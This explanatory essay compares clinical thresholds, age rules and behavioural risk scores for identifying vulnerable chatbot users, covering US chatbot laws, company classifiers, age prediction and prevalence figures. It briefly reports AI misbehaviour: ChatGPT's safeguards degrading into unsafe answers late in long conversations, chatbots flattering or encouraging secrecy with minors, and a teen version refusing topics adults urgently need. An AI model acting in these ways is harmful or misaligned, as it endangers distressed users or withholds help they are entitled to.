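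A revision that narrowed the definition of acute distress unexpectedly raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16%, mainly because the reworded questions left the language model undecided more often. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for users. When they asked the same language model to judge replies directly, it raised fewer false crisis alarms, but it also flagged 55 of 65 replies that already contained a crisis number as needing one.

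### What a transcript leaves out

A clinician who cannot tell whether someone is impaired can ask about their work, sleep and family, and observe how they look and sound. A transcript may contain none of this information, and may not show whether low mood has lasted two days or two months, or whether the person has attempted suicide before. A classifier that guesses someone's PHQ-9 answers from their messages is a new test, so the questionnaire's 88% sensitivity does not apply to it.

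OpenAI's short safety notes about earlier conversations supply some of the missing history, but they can include only what the user told the chatbot. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when the system should create a note, how much earlier context is relevant and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's own evaluations.

Unlike a classifier, a chatbot can ask questions. It could ask the Columbia questions when a user makes a worrying remark, although some people would lie or leave. Asking every user would be harder to justify, because people also use chatbots for unrelated things such as finding recipes. The 988 Lifeline asks every caller about suicide because they have contacted a suicide prevention service.

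The main argument for clinical thresholds is that researchers have tested them against interviews and, in some cases, later behaviour. In a study of adolescents who had already attempted suicide, those at Columbia levels 4 and 5 had higher odds of another attempt, though deaths are much harder to predict. The levels also give people a shared vocabulary. Columbia Psychiatry's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)* describes questions that anyone can ask, and the answers indicate how much support a person needs. A company reviewer and a hospital nurse could therefore mean the same thing by "level 4" and know what should happen next.

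One objection to clinical thresholds is that they can turn ordinary unhappiness into a medical matter. Psychiatric Times recommends watching and waiting in mild, doubtful cases because they usually become clearer within a month or two. A chatbot that recommends a therapist at the first sign of sadness does the opposite. But waiting is safe only if someone checks again, which a company can do only by continuing to monitor the user.

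Cut-offs also miss people who score just below them. In the PHQ-9 study, five of the 41 patients with major depression scored less than 10. A diagnosis is an even poorer guide to any one conversation, because people can be in crisis without one or be well despite having one. Clinical levels are therefore more useful for deciding how strongly a chatbot should respond once someone has answered questions than for deciding whom it should ask.

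### The five users under a clinical threshold

The 16-year-old would probably fall below every clinical cut-off. He is upset about a friend, but nothing in his messages suggests a disorder or suicidal thoughts. If he is losing sleep and doing badly at school, a clinician might find impairment, but his homework questions are unlikely to reveal it. His false date of birth doesn't affect whether he meets a clinical cut-off.

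The novelist would be at level 0 if she answered the Columbia questions herself. But a classifier that read her pages as statements about her might place her at level 5, because her character has a plan and intends to carry it out.

A rule based on diagnosis would count the adult with bipolar disorder as vulnerable even while they are planning lessons, but a rule based on current symptoms would not. OpenAI's taxonomy would also not include them unless their messages showed signs of mania or another problem. A rule based on symptoms suits this user better for now, but it would give the chatbot no reason to watch for early signs of an episode.

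The widower's remark about putting his affairs in order is relevant to the Columbia scale's question about preparations. Columbia University gives writing a will as one example, but a will counts only if the person wrote it in preparation for suicide. If the widower is grieving but not suicidal, a clinician would consider whether his low mood is normal bereavement before diagnosing depression.

The 29-year-old woman would be at level 5 if she answered truthfully, and she would meet the crisis line's definition of imminent risk if she was able to act and meant to do so soon. But she states no wish, intention or plan in her messages, so a classifier has none to assess. The rules that Lyu and colleagues tested might identify her, because they count some practical questions as warning signs even when the user expresses no distress. But they would also classify everyone who asked those questions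 for an everyday reason as in crisis.

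## Age rules

An age rule depends only on a date of birth, which a document can prove, while clinical thresholds depend on facts that a transcript rarely contains. American lawmakers have written several age rules for chatbots since 2025, all of which set the threshold at 18. The rules differ in what a company must know about a user's age before it owes that user extra protection.

### What the company has to know

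California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), mostly protects users of any age. An operator must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, which probably includes ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions.

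The extra duties apply when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. The operator must tell that user that the chatbot is artificial, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The law does not define "knows". A company that never asks about age will know of few minors, and it is unclear whether an estimate that an account probably belongs to a teenager counts as knowledge.

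A second California law, SB 1119, removes this incentive to avoid learning users' ages. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the duties towards known minors and requires operators either to determine each user's age or to apply most of the child protections to everyone. The device's operating system or app store will normally send a signal giving the user's age bracket. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a developer that receives this signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range even if it deliberately ignores the signal.

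The new duties are much more demanding than break reminders. By default, a child's chatbot must not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and the child can use it for only one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including simulated romantic interest, excessive flattery and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

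If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that operators would have to alert parents, but the law lets them choose either option. If an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent, if practicable.

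These duties begin on 1 July 2027. Most California laws take effect on 1 January, so the old duties towards known minors seem to lapse six months before the new ones start.

New York has also passed two laws. The first, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), applies to users of all ages. Operators of AI companions must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation in users and refer those users to crisis services. They must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

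Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature, such as flattery, claims to have human emotions and encouragement to keep conversations secret. An operator may offer these features only after an acceptable age check has shown that the user is not a minor. It can accept a user's statement that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, much like SB 243. But because the operator has to check, it cannot justify offering these features by saying it did not know the user's age.

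Two of the banned features could make it harder to help a teenager in distress. A chatbot may not ask a minor unsolicited questions about their emotions, or use what they said in an earlier session about their health or personal life. Because the text has no exception for safety, it could prevent a chatbot from asking a withdrawn teenager about suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI from using its safety notes about earlier conversations. California avoided the second problem because its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety.

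The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would go further than any of these laws. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Under the version the U.S. Congress published in May, companies would have to freeze every existing AI companion account until the user proved they were an adult. They would also have to check the age of new users and repeat the checks periodically. Anyone identified as a minor would lose access to AI companions. The checks would apply to every user, whether or not the company suspected that the user was a minor.

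The bill would also create criminal offences, with fines of up to $250,000, for making a chatbot available while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it urges minors towards suicide. Because these offences depend on what the company knew about the chatbot's conduct towards minors, prosecutors would not have to show that it knew a particular user's age. At the end of October, Levy (2026) wrote in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

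### Separate versions and minimum ages

Companies set different rules for the same age group. OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter content limits and no advertisements. Parents who link their accounts can manage some settings but cannot read the conversations.

Anthropic excludes minors from Claude.ai. Users must affirm that they are 18 or over when they set up an account, and in late 2025 Anthropic was developing a classifier to detect minors from subtler signs than a stated age. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters but still let them use the characters to make videos and stories.

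A company that sets a minimum age does not have to decide how its chatbot should talk to a 14-year-old. It also has fewer duties in California, where an operator that excludes children under SB 1119 needs little more than an age check and a published description of it. But a minor who remains on the service undetected gets the adult product, without parental controls or limits on use. Mistaking an adult for a minor could also be more serious, because the adult loses the account and not just some features, although Anthropic confirms that a user is a minor before closing the account.

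From January 2027, chatbots in New York with any of the 12 features will have to do more than ask users to affirm their age. One of these features is expressing personal opinions, so the requirement will probably apply to most general-purpose chatbots.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

ChatGPT's process starts with the date of birth a user gives at sign-up. Anyone who gives an age under 18 gets the teen protections immediately. OpenAI explained in January 2026 that, for other accounts, a model uses the stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and how their use changes over time. OpenAI's current help page also lists the general topics a user talks about. Neither source gives the weight of each signal.

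If the model is not confident, or has too little information, OpenAI applies the teen protections. This probably affects new accounts most, since they have the least history.

An account can later move from the adult version to ChatGPT for Teens if a new prediction suggests that its user may be a minor, even if they gave an adult's date of birth. The account stays active, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can ignore the prompt and continue with the teen protections, unless OpenAI sends a separate notice requiring verification.

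An adult who wants the restrictions removed can verify their age with Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If the user provides a document, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the selfie with the photograph on it. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

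After a successful age check, OpenAI no longer runs age prediction on the account. A selfie alone still gives only an estimate, and people just under 18 look much like people just over 18. A mistake at this stage could last longer than an ordinary wrong prediction because no later prediction would correct it.

Users who do not verify their age can still leave the teen version if ChatGPT later determines that they are 18 or over. Users with a verified date of birth move out of it when they turn 18.

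### Errors in both directions

OpenAI gives no error rate on either page. The best-known figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system at times mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week.

If that rate applied to all 100 million minors, the system would treat 12 million of them as adults, a sensitivity of 88%. The number of unprotected minors may have been lower, because teenagers who give their true age get the protections whatever the model predicts, and it is unclear whether the 12% includes them. If half of the 100 million had given their true age, and the error rate applied only to the other half, 6 million would have been in the adult version. The system may also have improved since.

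How much these errors matter depends on how much the two versions differ. The Journal reported the figure in a story about OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversations for adults, which the company's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed. OpenAI postponed the plan indefinitely in March 2026. If the company went ahead, a minor in the adult version could also be exposed to erotic conversations.

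OpenAI does not appear to have published a rate for the opposite error, mistaking adults for minors, but complaints show that it happens. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults, some of them paying subscribers, who had been put in the teen version. Several objected less to the restrictions than to having to upload a selfie to remove them. One wrote, "Great way to force people to upload selfies," and another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for one. Complaints cannot show how common the error is, because people who don't notice or don't mind the change have no reason to complain.

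Even a low rate of misclassifying adults as minors would affect many people, because adults probably outnumber minors on ChatGPT by a wide margin. The table assumes 100 million minors, nine adults for every minor and a sensitivity of 88%. The misclassification rates for adults are invented.

| Adults taken for minors | Number of adults affected | Share of flagged users who are minors |
|---|---|---|
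| 1% | 9 million | 91% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% |
| 10% | 90 million | 49% |

OpenAI applies teen protections when it is unsure of a user's age, so it misses fewer minors but treats more adults as teens. That seems reasonable while adults can correct the mistake in a few minutes. It is less reasonable if they cannot or will not send a selfie or an identity document, or if the teen version refuses to discuss something they urgently need to talk about.

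### The case for a fixed age

An age rule is predictable because parents, companies and courts can all apply "under 18" and get the same answer. It is also easier to enforce, and California can set penalties per affected child, up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A law that protected "distressed users" would lead to arguments over whom to count, since even the trainee psychologists who worked with Lyu and colleagues often disagreed about severity.

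With an age rule, companies also avoid guessing at a user's psychiatric condition. A record that someone is 15 carries less stigma than a record that they are probably depressed. It is also easier to correct, because a user can prove their age with a document, but no comparable document would prove that they are not at risk of suicide.

Another advantage is that minors usually have a parent or guardian with authority to act for them. A company can offer parental controls or alert a parent to a crisis without asking the child to choose a contact, whereas an adult has to nominate someone. Some parents are not safe to alert, and SB 1119 makes an exception when the notification would risk serious harm to the child.

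But an age rule is only as clear as the evidence of a user's age. If a company estimates age from behaviour, the rule covers accounts that resemble those of people under 18, and someone has to choose a threshold. The system then works much like a behavioural risk score, except that it estimates age rather than danger. It may be less intrusive than guessing whether someone is depressed, but it still relies on what people discuss and when they are awake.

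A clear age limit also does not establish how companies must treat users below it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that several categories in New York's law are broad or undefined. She questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, an operator might know that a user is 15 but not whether its chatbot may praise his essay.

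### Age as a proxy for risk

OpenAI bases its teen protections on research into child development, citing differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses, respond to their peers and regulate emotion. These are differences between groups that fade gradually with age, and nothing in that research suggests a sudden change at 18.

California's lawmakers already use more than one age cutoff. Under SB 1119, parental controls must let parents shut off access for children under 16, and the limits on memory are looser from age 16. Another California law signed the same day, on addictive features in social media, applies to users under 16. If 16-year-olds can cope with an endless feed but not with more than two hours of a chatbot, some difference between the products would have to explain it, since the age is the same.

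Suicide rates also fit poorly with a cutoff at 18. In the United States, the suicide rate is considerably higher among people in their early twenties than among teenagers, and it is highest among old men. Survey evidence suggests that people aged 18 to 21 ask chatbots for mental-health advice more often than younger teenagers do. An age rule would have given no extra protection to the distressed participants in the Australian study of companion-chatbot users, because they were all adults.

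None of this shows that a chatbot is as dangerous to a 22-year-old as to a 15-year-old. Younger teenagers might be easier for a chatbot to influence, even though fewer of them die by suicide. A direct test of the cut-off would compare how similar conversations affect people just below and just above 18, but nobody appears to have published one. The evidence for protecting teenagers is therefore stronger than the evidence for ending that protection at 18.

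Defenders of age rules can reply that the age line does not have to identify everyone at risk. California and New York both require crisis referrals for users of any age and add further rules for minors. Vulnerable adults therefore keep some protection, but only if they say something the system recognises. This combination does less to address over-inclusion, because the time limits apply to all teenagers, including the majority who will never have a dangerous conversation with a chatbot.

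### The five users under an age rule

Of the five users, age rules aim to protect only the 16-year-old, and whether they do depends on how the company learns his age. Under SB 243, he gets no extra protection because the company does not know he is a minor. New York's new law would withhold the 12 features until an age check showed he was an adult, so his false date of birth would not unlock them. California's new system would rely on the age signal from his device, which would be wrong if the device also had the wrong age.

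ChatGPT might infer from a teenage boy's homework questions and late hours that he is a minor. It would then apply its teen protections, although they might make no difference to a conversation about a friend. On Claude.ai, he could lose his account and, with it, the place where he talks about the friendship.

An age rule would not restrict an adult novelist writing about suicide, which is an advantage over a classifier that confuses her with her character. However, if ChatGPT mistook her for a teenager, she might have trouble getting help with the suicide in her book until she verified her age. Working late at night could contribute to that mistake, although the subject of her book is not a sign of youth.

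The adult with bipolar disorder could also plan lessons without interference. The main risk to them is that an age prediction system could mistake a teacher who asks about school subjects every evening for a pupil. Otherwise, the rule would treat them the same during a manic episode as it does now, when they are well.

Unlike the EU AI Act, the American laws treat age as a reason for concern only when the user is young, so the widower's age gives him no extra protection. If he is planning suicide, only the crisis duties that apply to everyone cover him, and a remark about putting his affairs in order may not be explicit enough to trigger them.

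Proving her age with a passport would only confirm that the rule does not cover the 29-year-old woman. The duties that California and New York impose towards all users apply when someone expresses suicidal thoughts, and she has expressed none.

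## Risk scores from conversation and behaviour

A behavioural risk score does not require a diagnosis or date of birth, and it can rise during a crisis and fall afterwards. The evidence may come from what the user says now, from how the conversation develops, or from patterns of use over several weeks. The systems that companies have described rely mostly on what users say.

### Choosing signals and labelling examples

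Designers of a risk score first decide which signals to count. A statement of suicidal intent is an obvious choice. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists subtler signs, such as feeling like a burden or cut off from other people. Past suicide attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors, but most chatbots have no record of them, so a score has to rely on weaker evidence.

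Experts then label examples, and their decisions affect how good the software appears to be. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested Sword Health's detector for longer conversations. The company employs most of the researchers. Five psychologists labelled 662 simulated conversations, and a conversation counted as unsafe if even one psychologist saw a risk that called for action.

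The psychologists agreed more about whether a conversation was risky than about when the risk began. When more than one saw a risk, they put its start at the same message in 61% of conversations, and more than one message apart in 25%. This partly explains why the detector recognised 92% of unsafe conversations but only 57% of unsafe messages. When the researchers instead required a majority of psychologists to see a risk, the share of harm-to-others flags that were correct fell from 84% to 55%, with no change to the software. The results for self-harm stayed about the same.

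### A fast classifier and a slower check

In Sword Health's detector, a small classifier reads each new message together with all the earlier ones and passes anything suspicious to a slower reasoning model. That model screens out exaggeration, metaphor and accounts of past events with no sign of current risk. OpenAI similarly combines a fast classifier with a reasoning model.

The slower reasoning model can only remove flags, so the system misses any case that the fast classifier misses. If the classifier catches 95% of true cases and the reasoning model confirms 90% of those, the system catches about 86%. Designers therefore usually set a low threshold for the classifier and use the reasoning model to filter out false alarms.

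Once the reasoning model confirms a risk, Sword Health's system gives the chatbot instructions based on clinical guidelines. In a test with simulated users, psychologists rated the replies without knowing that they were comparing two versions. The estimated probability of an appropriate response rose from 62.9% to 88.5% with OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 28.3% to 87.5% with Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model.

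A system can also give the chatbot a risk level for the user. In the *Risk and Refusal* (2026) experiment, "elevated" meant that a person seemed hopeless or felt like a burden but showed no clear sign of imminent danger. The chatbot had instructions to treat the level as context rather than established fact, and not to mention it. A user might therefore get more cautious replies without learning why. The experiment took the levels from existing labels on the test posts, so it did not test what happens when a classifier gets the level wrong.

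### How a conversation develops

People can move towards a crisis and back again within one conversation, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out. A designer therefore has to decide whether the highest score, the latest, the average or the trend matters most. The choice is important because a conversation that is getting worse can have the same average as one that is recovering. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* found varied patterns in its audit with simulated users, although it scored the chatbots' behaviour and not the users' risk. It sorted 810 conversations into four groups: those with almost no concerning behaviour, and those where such behaviour built up gradually, appeared early and persisted, or rose and then declined.

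*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and found that risk factors for psychological harm tended to recur in the next reply and to appear together. It treats one detection as insufficient evidence of harm, and repeated or simultaneous detections as signs of a possible trajectory. But repeated flags are not independent, and may all come from the same error. For example, a classifier that mistakes the first page of a novel for a confession will probably make the same mistake on the second page.

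*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) argues that classifiers trained to spot openly harmful text may also miss harm that depends on context. It proposes tracking the emotional drift of a conversation instead, using the chatbot's own probabilities for possible next words.

Long conversations contain the most evidence about a user's risk, but a chatbot's safeguards may weaken as the conversation grows. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned intent, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. A separate classifier can help if it does not also become less reliable as the conversation grows.

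### Patterns of use over weeks

A score could also include how many hours someone spends with a chatbot, how often they return, whether they use it through the night, and whether it seems to be replacing contact with other people. Companies already have some of these data. OpenAI, for example, uses times of activity to estimate age. ChatGPT also suggests breaks during very long sessions, which requires little data beyond the length of the session.

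Time spent using a chatbot is, by itself, poor evidence of vulnerability. A programmer may use one all day for work, while someone who has stopped seeing friends may use one for 20 minutes each night. In a four-week experiment that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025, people who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause.

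Exclusive attachment is closer to what a company wants to detect, but software can recognise it only if users mention the people they have stopped seeing. OpenAI's test for emotional reliance checks whether the model's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment, but it does not measure how attached any particular user has become.

Anthropic has a method that could combine evidence over a longer period. It summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic describes using this against misuse that may be visible only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations. If applied to distress, it could reveal a month of worsening mood, but it would also give the company something close to a psychological history of the user.

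### Claude

Anthropic's classifier on Claude.ai flags fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal ideation, so a flag means that a helpline might be useful, not that the company considers the user at risk.

The helpline banner may now also offer a digital safety plan, a short guide to a person's own warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The nonprofit Koko provides the tool, and Anthropic tells users that it does not send their conversations to Koko or to helplines. Using or ignoring these resources does not affect a user's account. A broad definition of a vulnerable user is easy to defend here because the user has so little at stake.

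A separate classifier also helps when a new chatbot model handles suicide and self-harm less well than the last one, because it can keep showing the banner while the company fixes the problem. In June 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of these subjects, which it largely fixed by changing the system prompt on Claude.ai.

### Ash

Ash is a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Its conversational model, trained on psychotherapy data, is supposed to recognise suicidal talk and recommend crisis services. An independent guardrail also reads the user's messages, without access to the model's replies. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study by Slingshot staff and academic researchers, describes how the two work together.

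Slingshot's guardrail starts with text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two messages about despair can have similar embeddings even if they share few words, and a model can learn which embeddings tend to belong to suicidal messages. Slingshot trained its guardrail on real use of the product instead of examples made up by its staff. The embedding model is fast and misses few cases, and a slower language model then checks the messages it flags.

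If the language model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. The system then monitors Ash's replies more closely for five exchanges or until the session ends, whichever comes first. Because the guardrail controls the banner, the conversational model can continue a calm discussion of a past suicide attempt without switching to a crisis script.

The guardrail and the conversational model can catch each other's mistakes. One user had explained a private set of symbols for self-harm and levels of danger. The guardrail did not react to later messages that contained only the symbols, but the conversational model recognised them and offered crisis resources. In an audit of 20,000 conversations, the model did the same in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the guardrail had missed.

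Staffing also determined a threshold in the audit. Another language model judged each conversation four times. For the September 2025 sample, clinicians reviewed every conversation that this model had flagged at least once and the guardrail had missed. They couldn't sustain that workload, so they required at least three flags for the December sample. The stricter rule would have cut September's flagged conversations from 576 to 258 and still included all three cases in which users had received no crisis resources.

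### ChatGPT

According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. The company said these models followed safety guidelines more consistently. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI had extended this routing to sensitive and emotional subjects in general.

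One user's test, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, found that even harmless expressions of affection triggered the switch. Others reported similar results. These tests suggest that the router was responding to emotion as well as distress, but they cannot show how often the switch happened, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since.

OpenAI sends the most serious flags to human reviewers and has also tried to make the chatbot better at recognising danger itself. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the risk emerged from the wider context rather than an explicit request. A spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT's training covers indirect cues (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). Neither statement says what share of at-risk users ChatGPT recognises.

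### Keeping or resetting a score

Ash's closer monitoring ends with the session, while OpenAI's safety notes carry information into later conversations for a limited time. The difference matters most for people whose condition changes slowly.

Suppose software gives each night's conversation a score from 0 to 1 and acts when the total exceeds 0.8. Before adding each new score, it could reset the total to zero, halve it, or keep it in full. The table uses invented scores for five nights.

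| User | Nightly scores | Reset each night | Old total halved | Old total kept in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting slowly worse | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Never flagged | Flagged from night 4 | Flagged from night 3 |
| One crisis, then recovery | 1.0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Flagged on night 1 | Flagged on night 1 | Flagged every night |
| Novelist | 0.5 every night | Never flagged | Flagged from night 3 | Flagged from night 2 |

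Resetting the score misses the person who is slowly getting worse, while keeping it in full continues to flag someone who has recovered. Halving it solves both problems but flags the novelist before it flags the person in trouble. Changing the rate of decay would not help, because her score is at least as high as that person's every night. The system could separate them only by reading each conversation more accurately.

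OpenAI's safety notes contain a description instead of a number, so the chatbot can consider why an earlier conversation was worrying. In the company's own tests of difficult suicide and self-harm cases, its updates improved safe responses by 50% within long conversations and 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so the figures do not show how many unsafe responses remained.

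Letting a risk score fade at a fixed rate also assumes that people recover at a predictable pace. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated series of 60 conversations, with a crisis halfway through, between an assistant with a memory and users modelled on 22 people's donated chat histories. After the crisis, the assistant's advice matched the user's readiness less well than in comparable stretches without a crisis, mainly because it recommended steps too soon. This happened most when recovery had stalled. The assistant also often failed to follow up, although asking how someone is doing would update a score more directly than waiting for it to fade.

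### Facebook's earlier system

Facebook built a risk score for suicide several years before ChatGPT was released. After a trial in the United States, it announced in November 2017 that it would use software in most other countries to look for posts and live videos that suggested suicidal thoughts. The software also considered friends' comments, such as "Are you OK?", which are absent from a private conversation with a chatbot. Reviewers assessed the flagged material and could offer support or contact emergency services.

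Early versions of Facebook's classifier produced too many false alarms because people often exaggerate with words such as "die" and "kill". Facebook said in 2018 that it improved the classifier by training it on posts that worried friends had reported but reviewers had judged not to show a real risk. These posts are especially useful because they resemble true cases.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the system had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year. He did not say how many of them had been in danger. The researchers Ian Barnett and John Torous criticised the company in 2019 for disclosing too little about how the system worked and whether it helped.

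Facebook kept the system and later extended it to Instagram. The company initially excluded the European Union, where privacy law restricts the processing of health data. In 2020 it introduced a limited version there that could hide or remove posts but did not send them to reviewers who might call for help.

### The problem of profiling

Chatbot companies can infer more than Facebook could from public posts, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell their friends. Users often expect these disclosures to stay private, but Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots lack protections equivalent to US medical privacy law. They also warn that a high-risk label can harm someone who is no longer in distress, and someone labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never expressed.

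Monitoring can also make users' conversations less reliable as evidence of risk. Some people avoid telling helplines about suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospital treatment. If users expect similar consequences from a chatbot, those with the most to hide may say less, which would lower their scores. Companies can reduce this risk by telling users what a flag leads to and by limiting how long they keep the information.

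A company might reply that reading messages for signs of danger is less intrusive than asking everyone for a psychiatric history. That is a good argument for a classifier that checks the current conversation, shows a banner and stores nothing, but a much weaker one for a risk score that the company keeps on someone for months.

### The five users under a behavioural risk score

The 16-year-old's messages about his friend would probably get a low score, whatever date of birth he had given. His late hours might raise it a little, but many students are awake then. If the quarrel led to thoughts of suicide and he wrote about them, the score could rise the same night, while a classification based on age or diagnosis could not change in response.

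How much a flag affects the novelist depends on what it triggers. Claude.ai would show her the banner by design, perhaps several times in a working day since it can return after about two hours, but that is a minor nuisance. A score kept across conversations and linked to alerts would be much worse for her, because every chapter would add to it.

Planning lessons would add nothing to the risk score of the adult with bipolar disorder, who would get the protection only if their conversations or behaviour changed. A sudden run of long, excited conversations at four in the morning might indicate the start of a manic episode before the user noticed it, but it could also come from preparing for a school inspection. In 2025 OpenAI described a user who had not slept for two nights and felt invincible, and said that ChatGPT might fail to detect the danger.

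The widower's remark about his affairs is too ambiguous to score with confidence. It would be more worrying after messages about his wife's death and less worrying in a conversation about solicitors. A system with an intermediate risk level could prompt the chatbot to ask what he meant, whereas one with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels would have to apply one of them despite the ambiguity.

The 29-year-old woman would probably score close to zero, because she expressed no more distress in her earlier conversations than in her latest message. Software might connect her practical questions if she asked them over several days, but it would raise the same false alarms as the rules that Lyu and colleagues tested. Her hours of use might look like anyone else's.

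## How many users count as vulnerable

An age rule covers far more people than a rule about suicidal planning. ChatGPT has had about 100 million users under 18 each week. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so that is roughly 1.2 million people.

Other estimates range from 0.01% to almost 20%, mostly because the studies counted different things. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) rated how vulnerable users seemed in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Both lead authors worked for Anthropic at the time, so this is also a company's measurement of its own product. Two other studies come from outside the companies, by a team led from the research institute RAND. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available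 Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21.

The 2.1%, 8.2% and 3.2% in the table follow from numbers in the studies.

| Share | Unit | Period | What counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
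| 0.15% | ChatGPT users | One week | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI |
| 0.05% | ChatGPT messages | Not stated | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent | OpenAI |
| 0.07% | ChatGPT users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI |
| 0.01% | ChatGPT messages | Not stated | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI |
| 0.15% | ChatGPT users | One week | Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI |
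| 0.03% | ChatGPT messages | Not stated | Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| About 0.3% | Claude conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | Severe vulnerability | Sharma and colleagues |
| 2.1% | Claude conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | Moderate or severe vulnerability | Sharma and colleagues |
| 0.21% | Public ChatGPT conversations | Not stated | A real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem | McBain and colleagues (conversations) |
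| 4.90% | Public ChatGPT conversations | Not stated | Any mental-health content | McBain and colleagues (conversations) |
| 19.2% | Americans aged 12–21 | Ever, as of November 2025 | Asked a chatbot for mental-health advice | McBain and colleagues (survey) |
| 8.2% | Americans aged 12–21 | At least monthly | Asked a chatbot for mental-health advice | McBain and colleagues (survey) |
| 3.2% | Americans aged 12–21 | At least weekly | Asked a chatbot for mental-health advice | McBain and colleagues (survey) |

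Some users show signs of more than one of OpenAI's three categories of risk, so the share who fall into at least one is between 0.15% and 0.37% of weekly users, or 1.2 million to 3 million people.

A person's problem may be apparent in only a small part of their use. For attachment, the share of messages is a fifth of the share of users, and for psychosis or mania it is a seventh. If these users send as many messages as the average user, most of their messages show no sign of the problem. If they send more, an even smaller proportion of their messages show signs of it.

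OpenAI called its figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change significantly. Researchers were still using them a year later, for example in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. OpenAI has also begun to publish figures on teenagers. According to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity in a single week, but this figure does not measure how many are in distress. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the company released its first report on teen use in October 2026.

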